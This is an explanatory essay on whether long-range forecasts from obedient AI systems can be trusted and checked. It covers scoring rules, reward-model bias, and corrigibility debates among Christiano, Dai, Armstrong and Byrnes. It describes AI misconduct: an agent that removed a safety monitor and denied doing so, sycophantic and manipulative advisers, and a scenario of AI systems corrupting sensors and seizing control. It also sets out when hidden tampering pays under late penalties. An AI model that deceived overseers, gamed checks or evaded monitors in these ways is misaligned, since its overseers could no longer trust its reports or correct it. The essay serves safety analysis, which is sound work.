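# Long-Term Forecasts from Obedient AI: Whether They Can Be Trusted and How to Check Them

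## What is being asked of the AI, and why distant forecasts are hard to check

Companies train large language models, which are programs that produce text, to do what people ask. Some people ask about the future, such as what a new tax will do to rents or what the next AI model will do to the labour market. In *The importance of AI character*, an essay from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives and to draft legislation. Such advice depends on consequence forecasts, which are probabilities or descriptions of what will follow if someone takes a given action. People learn to trust weather forecasts by checking them against the next day's weather, but a consequence forecast may concern a date ten years away, and people have to decide whether to act on it long before then.

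Suppose a developer is about to release an AI product that can do most of the work of an accounts department. Its managers ask the company's own model whether, if they release it, a smaller share of working-age adults will have jobs in December 2036 than in December 2026. The model replies with a probability and three pages of reasoning. The managers have to decide this month, but the forecast's horizon, the time between making it and being able to know the truth, is ten years. The ground truth will be the employment figures for 2036, not anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

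### How developers train a system to obey

The model in this example is obedient. Its developer has trained it to carry out instructions and accept correction, without aims of its own for the world. MacAskill and Davidson contrast obedience with an "ethical" design, in which the AI steers towards outcomes in the long-term interest of society or the user. OpenAI leans towards obedience. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

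The developer first trains the model to imitate an enormous body of text by predicting which word comes next. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why language models assert falsehoods so smoothly, describes the three stages that follow in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. AI systems can do some of the rating in place of people.

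Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for training the reward model. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the developer minimises

−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ),

where R is the mark and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's mark pulls ahead of the other's. Whether either answer was true appears nowhere in it. Truth gets in only if the raters can recognise it and prefer it.

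Developers around the world have also begun to publish specifications of what they want training to produce, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI reorganised its own, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. It called faithfulness "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and its definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

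Some of the new text bears directly on the managers' question. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should raise consequences that a user has overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. It should also be corrigible, which means that it supports people's attempts to correct it or shut it down and keeps them informed enough to do so. (Alignment theorists disagree about how much warning of distant harm that disposition would produce.)

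A model that followed this text would tell the managers about the job losses whether or not they wanted to hear it. But OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). One reason OpenAI gave in March, which matters a good deal for forecasts, is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those in training. Raters may score a model that has learned to predict carefully the same as one that has learned to write like a careful forecaster.

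### Skill, candour and a way to check

The managers need three things to rely on the model's answer, and obedience alone guarantees none of them. The model must be skilled at forecasting employment ten years ahead. It must be candid, meaning that it reports the probability it arrived at. And somebody must be able to check its skill and candour before 2036.

The most obvious problem is that an obedient AI may lack skill at forecasting. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls intelligence and obedience independent qualities, meaning that an AI of any level of intelligence could be fully obedient. It also follows that an obedient system can know little about labour markets, and it will still give the managers a number if they ask for one. Perhaps no forecaster, human or machine, can say much about a ten-year question like theirs. Only measurement can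 show how far ahead a system can forecast well.

A system that obeys perfectly, even where nobody could catch it disobeying, will give an honest forecast if its managers ask for one. Barak does not assume that such obedience comes automatically. His definition of solved alignment requires the system to report its reasoning, observations and choices faithfully as well as to obey, and he counts honesty in settings "too hard for us to verify" among the objectives that people will struggle to supervise. He is optimistic that training can achieve both obedience and honesty, though he says his essay does not argue for this.

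Obedience can make a system less candid, because the system has more than one party to obey. Under OpenAI's Spec, objectivity is a default that users and developers can override by explicitly asking the model to take a particular perspective. If the company's communications staff have set the model up to argue for the launch, an economist who queries it afterwards may get that argument.

Checking the forecasts depends on the tests people devise and on when the outcomes are known. An obedient system can cooperate with those tests, but it cannot make the 2036 figures available any sooner.

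### What the Brier score rewards

Where questions do resolve, forecasters have a measure of accuracy that also makes candour pay. The Brier score, in the form that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use, is

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the model's real belief, in the sense of the estimate that its own computation supports, is a 0.7 probability that employment falls. It could report that figure or some other.

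| Reported probability | Score if employment falls | Score if it does not | Expected score, given a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two possible scores by 0.7 and 0.3. A report of 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a report of 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Exaggeration gains a little if employment falls and loses a lot if it does not. For any belief p and report q, the expected score works out as

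p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the forecaster's uncertainty, and no choice of report can reduce it. The term (q − p)² penalizes misreporting and is zero only when the report q equals the belief p.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real probability. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1.0, and so would do best to claim certainty. Marking language models simply right or wrong has a related defect, since it encourages them to guess when they are uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence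 with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the score for correctness. By the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an answer given with full confidence scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right gets its highest expected score, 0.49, by stating a confidence of 0.7.

Checking a forecast requires knowing the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training forecasters with proper scoring rules on real-world events, with rewards that arrive only after the events resolve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that waiting for events to resolve is too slow for training, and describes a project that avoids the wait by using past events. A model whose training text stops at a certain date has no knowledge of later events, so researchers can ask it to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. To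 do the same for a ten-year question, they would need a capable model whose knowledge stops in 2016, and its answers would cover only a single decade.

### When a judge stands in for the outcome

The developer cannot wait until 2036 to score the employment forecast, so during training a judge scores it now. Let J(q) be the score the judge gives to a report of q. In the Brier calculation, the belief p mattered because it set the weight on each possible outcome. J(q) does not depend on the outcome, so p drops out, and the best report is the q with the highest J(q).

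Suppose the judge privately expects a probability of 0.9 and marks answers down by their squared distance from that figure. A report of 0.7 then loses 0.04 points and a report of 0.9 loses nothing, whatever the system itself believes. If the judge has no view but is impressed by firm answers, the system scores best by reporting a probability close to 0 or 1. In both cases, a system that believes the probability is 0.7 no longer has an incentive to say so.

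A real judge, such as an economist, can spot a wrong statistic or a bad inference, and to that extent a better forecast gets a better mark. But the figures from Karvetski and colleagues are discouraging. They analysed a forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 in which people gave probabilities for geopolitical events and wrote down their reasons. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, human ratings of the written reasons correlated with the accuracy of the forecast at only 0.07. The same ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, which was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Ratings were much better at telling good forecasters from bad ones over many questions, with a correlation of 0.40, but this is more useful for choosing an adviser than for deciding whether to believe one answer.

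Reward models show a similar weakness. Leng and colleagues took identical answers and attached a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the original data marked the answer as the worse of its pair. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a slightly different pattern. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedging but did not favor emphasis. Both the preference for high confidence scores and the bias against hedging put a candid forecast of 0.7 at a disadvantage.

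These models were small by today's standards, and the fault can be partly repaired. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. In one test, on school mathematics problems, this cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points, and accuracy rose as well. But the method still relies on the preference data to determine which answers deserve confidence. Those data are a decent guide for arithmetic, but for forecasts of employment in 2036 they would reflect what the raters found plausible.

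### The choice nobody makes

The employment figures for 2036 will settle only part of what the managers asked. They will show whether a plain forecast such as "Employment will be lower in 2036" was right, but the managers need a conditional forecast for each option: the probability of a fall if they release the product, and the probability if they hold it back. Suppose the model's real beliefs are 0.7 and 0.4. Releasing the product then adds 30 percentage points to the risk, and that difference should weigh on the decision.

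If the company releases the product, the outcome can be used to score the 0.7 forecast. The 0.4 forecast can never be scored, because the world in which the company held back did not happen. The model could have reported 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 for that world and received the same Brier score, but the managers would have been led to think that the product endangers jobs, makes no difference or protects them, respectively. *Save 2050* (2026), a design for a worldwide prediction platform, acknowledges that for some counterfactual claims no single fact will ever provide a complete ground truth. Warnings are the hardest forecasts to check. If the model reports 0.95 for a release and the managers cancel it, that forecast is never scored, and no one can tell whether it was a false alarm or the cancellation prevented a disaster.

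Experiments can provide some of the missing comparison. The company could release the product in randomly chosen regions and compare them with the others. This works for effects that appear quickly and stay within a region, but a ten-year shift in a national labour market is unlikely to do so.

### Deception, sycophancy and honest error

Suppose the model had reported 0.2, the managers went ahead because this reassured them, and employment fell. One bad outcome does not prove that 0.2 was a bad forecast, but if it was, the remedy depends on how the model came to report 0.2.

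The system may have computed 0.7 and reported 0.2 so that the managers would release the product. This would be deliberate deception, and in a system meant to have no aims of its own, it would mean that the training had failed. The worry is plausible, since Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. Investigators can catch a denial like that by checking a log of the agent's actions. They can't yet check a forecast about 2036 against a record of what happened, so they would have to search the system's written reasoning or internal computations for an estimate that differs from the reported one.

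Or the system may have picked up that the managers wanted to launch and adjusted its answer to suit them. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true, can arise without any plan when a system is trained on ratings from people who like agreement. In the discussion under his essay, Barak reads an episode of sycophancy in OpenAI's models as a symptom of mixed objectives, in which the aim of satisfying the user competes with the aim of following the Spec. The managers can easily test for it by asking again, either in the voice of a trade union opposed to the launch or without revealing who is asking, and seeing whether the 0.2 changes. A lasting fix has to come from the developer, who must change which answers the ratings reward.

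The remaining possibility is that the system computed 0.2, reported 0.2 and was wrong, and that its three pages were good enough to persuade their readers. *The Polite Liar* attributes such fluency to training, in which models learn to produce what looks like knowledge because raters reward it. Looking inside the system would reveal no discrepancy, since the report matches the estimate, and asking in another voice would produce the same number. Evidence about the world could expose the error, such as forecasts by others working from different data, or the system's record on questions that have already resolved, though nearly all of those had horizons far shorter than ten years.

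## Whether an obedient system would warn its user: Christiano's argument and the objections

The managers in the accounts-software example asked about employment in 2036, but many people who release a product would never think to ask. Suppose the managers had told the model only to draft a launch plan, and while drafting it the model estimated that a release would raise the probability of a fall in employment from 0.4 to 0.7. A system trained to do as people ask might not report that estimate, because nobody asked for it.

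Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, has argued for a kind of obedience that would lead a model to warn its user, even though the model has no aims of its own for 2036. The computer engineer Wei Dai and others have objected that such a system could go along with its user's mistakes, or talk its user into new ones, without disobeying.

### Why staying informed counts as a short-term preference

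In *Act based agents*, Christiano describes systems that serve their users' short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what people want done next as a step towards something else. In his chess example, a player choosing a move may have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), the outcome of the game, and even living a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves the preferences closest to the move. A system that served the preference for a fulfilling life would need its own theory of what such a life is, and it might resist anyone who tried to change that theory.

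Such a system could still warn the managers about the launch plan, because people also have short-term preferences about how an assistant treats them. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano lists things he would like AI to help him do, such as correct any mistakes he made in building it, avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions and remain in control of his resources. He calls a system that helps in these ways corrigible, a broader use of the word than the one in OpenAI's Spec. The managers presumably want to hear about serious consequences before they commit themselves, and a system that serves this preference will tell them about the 0.7. It will do so even if it gives no weight to the workers of 2036, because the managers want to know this month.

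The system has to predict that preference correctly, and Christiano thinks this is easy. His example is an agent that chooses actions by predicting how happy people would say they were with each one. If it is considering an action precisely because the action would mislead the user, it will almost certainly predict that the user would object. Christiano argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is simpler than devising the plan, so a system that can devise a deceptive plan can also predict that people would object to it.

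He contrasts this agent with one that accepts correction only because it shares its user's long-term values. A slight difference in values would then make the system and its user adversaries, and the system would have a reason to withhold a warning. Errors should matter less in an act-based agent. Even a rough model of the managers' preferences includes their wish for a better model, so the system would ask questions and accept corrections. Christiano compares good behaviour to a crater in which a system ends up in the same place wherever it lands. He sets aside situations unlike those in training, where the system's predictions about people may fail. A question about a new technology's effects over ten years could easily create such a situation.

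A more basic limit is that a system can only disclose a harm it has foreseen, and Christiano concedes that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user". He expects people to keep up by consulting other AI systems, delegating to experts they trust, and taking days over decisions that an AI makes in seconds. If people cannot understand how an action helps them, the system does not take it. This rule protects the managers from plans they would regret, but it also weakens warnings, because advice to delay the launch would have to rest on reasoning that the managers could follow and assess. A few extra days of study may not help them much with a claim about 2036.

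### What "on reflection" adds

In 2019 Christiano examined whether people with aligned AI could gain resources and influence as effectively as unaligned AI systems could. In the discussion that followed, Dai objected that people make mistakes about what serves their long-term interests. An AI that respects those mistakes, Dai argued, will do much worse than one that understands people's goals and plans accordingly, especially if unaligned systems can exploit the mistakes. The managers, for example, might mistakenly regard national employment as somebody else's concern, and a system that deferred to them on this would leave the employment figure out.

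Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like making money while leaving the owner in control of the company and its profits, not "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai then pointed to an earlier post in which Christiano had described a system that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't try to serve the user's long-term values by pursuing very different goals. It seemed to Dai that Christiano used "short-term" narrowly when arguing that his systems were safe and much more broadly when arguing that they could compete.

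The complaint had some basis. Christiano explained that the narrow designs were components for training a more capable system, which people would then deploy. He also admitted that another early post had used "narrow" for what he now called "short-term". But his main clarification was that corrigibility concerns "short-term preferences-on-reflection", roughly what a person would want to happen in the near future if they had a long time to think about it.

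Christiano's argument needs the words "on reflection" because people often cannot tell whether they are informed or in control. A manager who has just read a skilful but misleading report feels well informed. A system that went only by her present opinion could satisfy her wish to be informed by making her feel informed. On reflection, she wants to actually be informed.

Short-term preferences are about the near future, but people can hold them for long-term reasons. One commenter worried that a system serving short-term preferences would feed people junk food, since they enjoy it and avoid it only for their later health. Christiano answered that people rank near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences. The managers can likewise judge a launch this month partly by its consequences in 2036.

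The possible readings lead to different behaviour when the managers ask only for a launch plan.

| What the system serves | What it does with the 0.7 |
|---|---|
| The instruction as worded | Leaves it out, because nobody asked |
| What the managers would now say they want | Includes it if they already regard employment as relevant |
| What they would want in the near term, on reflection | Includes it even if they would now wave it away, provided the system has worked out correctly what they would conclude |

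Dai saw a danger in the last reading. If the system concluded that someone pressing the off-switch would, on reflection, prefer it to keep running, it would act against them. Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if people on reflection want it to be, and suggested that developers might enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution. A forecaster might similarly leave out the employment figure because it concluded that the managers, on reflection, would rather not see it.

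Dai's later *List of resolved confusions about IDA* summarizes what such exchanges cleared up. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's plan for training strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones.) The list distinguishes short-term preferences from narrow ones, which answers the charge of shifting between two meanings. But it also records that a system may correctly learn that its user wants to be able to correct it, and still behave badly because it has misjudged what the user would want on reflection. When Dai raised this, Christiano agreed that the AI would still need to be trying to do the right thing, and said this seemed to be the main way people would fail.

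The managers would therefore rely on the system's theory of how they would reason, which is hard for them to inspect. Dai notes in the list that such a system would also serve its developer and perhaps government agencies, and calls the phrase "corrigible to the user" very misleading. In this example, the developer is also the company that wants to sell the accounts software.

### An honest adviser with a slight bias

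Even if the system decides to tell the managers about employment, it still has to choose what to tell them. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will without lying, by putting a few flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top.

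A good valet would ask what the billionaire cares about and pick a representative selection. But Armstrong supposes that the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, animal suffering, or the billionaire's own community, and each would fit those vague ideas. Armstrong concludes that rules against particular methods, such as lying and threatening, are pointless if an AI could lead people to the same conclusions through a pleasant conversation. Judging whether the AI had led them astray would require knowing what they should have ended up valuing.

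A forecast is a better case than a will in one respect, because the managers can be factually right or wrong about it. But until 2036, the managers are in much the same position as the billionaire.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Christiano proposed detecting a manipulative AI by questioning it. The user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admits that it wants to persuade the user of some view, the user tells it to stop. If it conceals this, the user keeps asking related questions until its answers conflict. An AI could escape detection only by maintaining an elaborate set of lies, and Christiano hoped that this would leave no unclear cases between corrigible systems and deceptive ones.

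Dai replied by describing an adviser that passes all of these tests. It says openly that it thinks the user is mistaken about something important, and offers to set out the best arguments on both sides. It is sincere, but its understanding is slightly wrong because it gives some types of argument too much weight, and its effort to make the case easy to understand also makes it very convincing. The user asks questions, gets honest answers, finds nothing wrong and comes away believing something false. Dai's main example was a moral belief, but he noted that the same could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of strategy.

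Selection alone can move a reader a long way. Suppose that twelve equally strong considerations bear on the employment question, six pointing towards a fall and six against it, and that each one doubles the odds in its direction. A manager who starts at even odds and hears all twelve will end where she began, with a probability of 0.5. But the model's three pages have room for only six. If it chooses four considerations against a fall and two in favour, because those are the ones it finds clearest, the odds against a fall become

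2⁴ ÷ 2² = 4 to 1,

and her probability of a fall drops to 0.2. Every argument she read was sound. If the system had weighed all twelve fairly for itself, it would still report 0.5, and the mismatch with its own three pages might alert her. Dai's adviser has the bias in its own judgment, so it would report 0.2 as well.

Armstrong added that a true answer can still mislead. A valet who had rigged the albums, if asked what he was doing, could reply that he was helping his employer to write his will. Another commenter, the researcher Rohin Shah, would judge the AI by its motives. On his view, an AI that steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because this makes its own job easier is not corrigible, but one that does so because it has noticed he is frugal may well be. Ideally it would also list the other arguments that might sway him and ask which he would endorse. Shah's distinction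 seems right as an account of corrigibility, but it counts Dai's adviser as acceptable even though the managers still believe the figure of 0.2.

Christiano's goal was an AI that helps people think in the way they want help, not one that eliminates error, and he pointed out that people who deliberate alone also get things wrong. He made a similar point about a darker thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, which compared a corrigible AI to a messiah. The messiah means well, listens to criticism and is open about his plans, yet his followers might drink cyanide at his suggestion. In the AI version, a system rescues humanity from war and disease, then leads people by steps they approve of into permanent bliss before they have considered the suffering of wild animals.

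Christiano asked why people with AI assistants should reason any worse than people do today. The author withdrew the claim that the AI would have an incentive to turn its users into yes-men, but maintained that approving each step does not determine where the steps lead.

Comparing the managers with people who reason alone is fair, as long as AI improves all kinds of thinking at about the same rate. Christiano himself doubted that it would. Replying to Dai under Armstrong's post, he named as a general problem that AI may gain its greatest advantage over people in tasks with rapid feedback. Persuasion is such a task, since an adviser can see within minutes whether somebody agrees. Ten-year forecasting is at the other extreme. A system could therefore become much better at explaining its view of 2036 than at forming one, even though everyone involved wanted the truth. (How far persuasiveness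 and accuracy come apart in practice is a matter for experiments.)

### Why a useful adviser cares what its user believes

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, rejected the idea of avoiding the problem by building an adviser that supplies information and has no stake in what people conclude from it. He found a lot to like in this design, but an adviser that has discovered something new and unintuitive must notice where its listeners are confused and look for a better way to explain it. To do that, it has to care whether they understand. Good teaching and manipulation both involve this effort to change people's minds.

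Byrnes considered several other ways to distinguish counsel from manipulation and found problems with all of them. Developers could penalise an AI for changing what people want, relative to what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but a plain statement of fact can change that too. They could also ask whether the AI moves people towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he does not know how to train a system to aim for it and is not sure that unlimited reflection has a definite result. He suspects that people call an influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they do not, and that the distinction has no precise definition.

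The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed in a comment on a draft. He argued that a capable mind breaks problems into parts, and that the processes working on each part must somehow avoid overwriting one another's goals. He took this as evidence that a natural notion of non-manipulation exists, though he could not say what it was. Byrnes was not persuaded. He thought people keep their larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on a part of it. Neither had a definition a developer could use. Byrnes limits his pessimism to brain-like AI. He declines to comment on language models, for which learning from human judgments about good and bad influence may look like the obvious solution.

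Christiano's approach offers one way to use such judgments. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes explains it by comparing two ways of building human approval into an AI. If the AI tries to maximise the approval it will receive in the future, it does well by brainwashing the person who gives it. If it instead submits each plan to the person's current judgment, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, because they have not yet been brainwashed and dislike the idea. Byrnes compares the second design to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They might succeed in tricking that person into thinking they are honest, but the thought of doing so already feels shameful.

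The arrangement has two weaknesses that matter for forecasts. First, nobody can review the millions of plans that an AI considers, so the AI must consult a learned imitation of its supervisor, which may differ from the real one. Second, the imitation is limited to what the supervisor knows. It cannot usefully evaluate a plan that relies on physics the supervisor has never heard of, and it would have the same trouble with an economic argument that the managers do not understand.

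The arrangement also doesn't solve the problem of Dai's adviser. The managers would approve the plan "Explain the employment effects as clearly as possible" today, without any brainwashing, even though that plan misleads them.

### An economy in which nobody reports trouble

In 2021 Christiano published a story about what might happen when the people an AI system advises can no longer follow its arguments. He did not present it as his main expectation. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse.

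AI systems begin by running factories and investing money using complicated forecasts. As the economy speeds up, people lose the ability to judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by whether the products sell and their savings grow. People discover some early failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the balance looks good. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent earnings that it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that everything there appears fine.

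When people discover a fraud, they respond sensibly. They heavily penalize the system responsible, correct the false audit and train on the corrected figures, and add satellites and cameras. The systems learn that today's figures matter only as a clue to the real goal, which includes making sure that nothing looks suspicious next year. For a long time this works very well. People are healthier, richer and better educated, and they avoid any disaster that would show up on camera because the forecasts include it.

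But by now other AI systems have built most of the sensors, the auditors and the systems that check the auditors, and all of these AI systems have learned never to report a problem. In the end the AI systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with images of everything going perfectly. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No forecast warned of this, because the systems had learned to predict what the instruments would show, which was that nothing was wrong.

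The distinction also applies to the managers' question. Their ground truth is employment in 2036, but they will see a published statistic. Today a national statistics office, independent of the model, produces that figure. If AI systems came to collect and audit the data too, a forecaster could predict the published number correctly every time while misjudging how many people had jobs.

Christiano's story also includes watchdogs, AI systems trained to explain to people why they should be worried. At first these lead to real reforms, but later the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell whether it is true. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in terms people would understand, while other auditors always report that all is well.

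A warning is useful only if it is more likely when there is danger than when there is none. Suppose that 1% of factories are dangerous, and that a watchdog raises the alarm at 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. The probability that a factory is dangerous, given an alarm, is

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.011,

so the alarm has moved it from 1% to about 1.1%. The watchdog misses very little and people are still right to ignore it. It need not have any wish to deceive them. Its training rewarded alarming stories, and the people doing the rewarding could not check which were true. A developer who tried to fix an over-cautious or over-cheerful forecaster by rewarding the opposite tone would run into the same difficulty.

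### What late punishment teaches

The penalties in the story are meant to make the systems honest, but Christiano explained in 2022 how they could make the systems dishonest. He was replying to an essay by Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman on whether AI systems would come to pursue long-term goals.

Christiano's example is a system that writes software for a business. Its owner can judge the code by reading it and asking for an explanation, or by running it and checking results such as resource use and what customers say in the first hour. Results are often the better guide, particularly when the system knows more about software than its owner does. But judging by results also rewards code that falsifies the logs or fakes customer reports. The owner might discover the tampering weeks later by talking to some customers directly. The natural response is to train the system on the case as an example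 of what not to do.

Training of this sort will quickly get rid of the behaviour the owner found. Christiano pointed out that the system may learn either not to tamper at all or to avoid only the tampering that the owner would later catch. Both score equally well on every case the owner knows about.

A simple calculation shows why larger penalties do not remove the second possibility. Let G be what tampering adds to the score if nobody finds out, P the penalty if somebody does, and d the probability of discovery. Tampering changes the expected score by

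(1 − d)G − dP,

which is positive whenever d is less than G ÷ (G + P). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, tampering pays if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. No finite penalty brings it to zero, so there is always some sufficiently well-hidden tampering that pays.

For a forecaster, the equivalent of tampering is giving a reassuring answer that its own computation does not support. Suppose that after three years the developer finds the forecasts that were falsely reassuring and trains the model against them. The model may become candid about everything, or only about what people will check within three years, while still giving them false reassurance about 2036. Its record on resolved questions would be excellent in both cases.

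Late punishment also gives a system reason to consider a longer period. A system judged on its first hour needs to look good only for that hour, but if discoveries made a year later count against it, it does better by considering what people will find in a year. Christiano concluded that people who wanted only a short-term task done could create an AI with long-term goals this way. He added that this could happen even if nobody trained on the bad cases. If 95% of systems took short-term chances to tamper and 5% had long-term goals and waited, discarding those caught tampering would leave the 5%.

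One commenter objected that companies would have to ignore a problem that was costing them money. The commenter argued that hiding every trace of tampering is very hard, so some of the damage would surely be discovered and cause alarm. Christiano agreed that AI systems would not be especially good at tampering until training made them so. He worried that companies could quickly make each visible problem go away with a little more training, without finding out which of the two lessons the system had learned. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each course of treatment makes sense for the patient but the bacteria that survive are resistant.

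The argument does not show how often training would teach the wrong lesson, which is an empirical question. Honesty also scores well in training, and it may be simpler to learn than constantly estimating what people will discover. Christiano put the chance of a significant problem with tampering at about 40% if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022, and called this a wild guess. Later in the discussion, he said he could accept a 75% chance that having AI systems check one another's work would be good enough. He thought 90% was too high but plausible, and 99% was hard to defend.

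None of these failures requires a system that starts with a hostile goal. Dai's adviser is honest throughout, and the watchdogs do what their training rewarded. The software writer starts with only a tendency to do what scores well, though by the end it may be concealing things on purpose. Christiano treated hostile goals as a separate route to disaster. A system that acquired an unrelated long-term goal during training would have a reason to score well, since a poor score might lead its developers to change that goal. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

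A forecaster of that kind would give accurate answers as long as accuracy kept its developers satisfied, and would mislead them when a false forecast served its goal better.

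## How well AI systems forecast, and over what horizons: ForecastBench and Metaculus

Even an AI system that withheld nothing from the managers would be no help with 2036 if it could not forecast. Two organisations regularly measure forecasting skill on questions that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, and the forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. In the latest results from both, the best AI systems are about level with the best people, but those results come almost entirely from questions that resolved within months.

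### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asks only about events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot pass by having read the answers. Every night an automated system collects questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting websites, which supply "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The other five are databases on subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. The system uses templates to turn their data into "dataset" questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. AI developers receive a new set of questions every two weeks and send back probabilities.

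For comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2024 each superforecaster spent nine days on 20 questions from a set of 200. They worked alone for about half that time, then read one another's forecasts and discussed them. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public. The best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the crowd's forecasts on market questions in its prompt. The best system without them scored 0.136.

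Newer AI systems have answered different questions from the ones the superforecasters saw, and some sets are harder than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes the correction for difficulty. On a market question, difficulty is measured by the Brier score of the market price. If the market gave a probability of 0.6 to an event that happened, its score was 0.16. A forecaster who said 0.7 scored 0.09 and gets credit for beating the market by 0.07. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from all the forecasters' results on it.

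Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", which takes the square root of the average Brier score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. Someone who always says 0.5 gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* first called this index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error back into the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for giving more extreme probabilities than they believe. Over hundreds of questions this incentive almost disappears, because forecasts that improve the expected average Brier score nearly always improve the index too.

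### The July 2026 result

In January 2026, superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) equated this lead to about a year of AI progress and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

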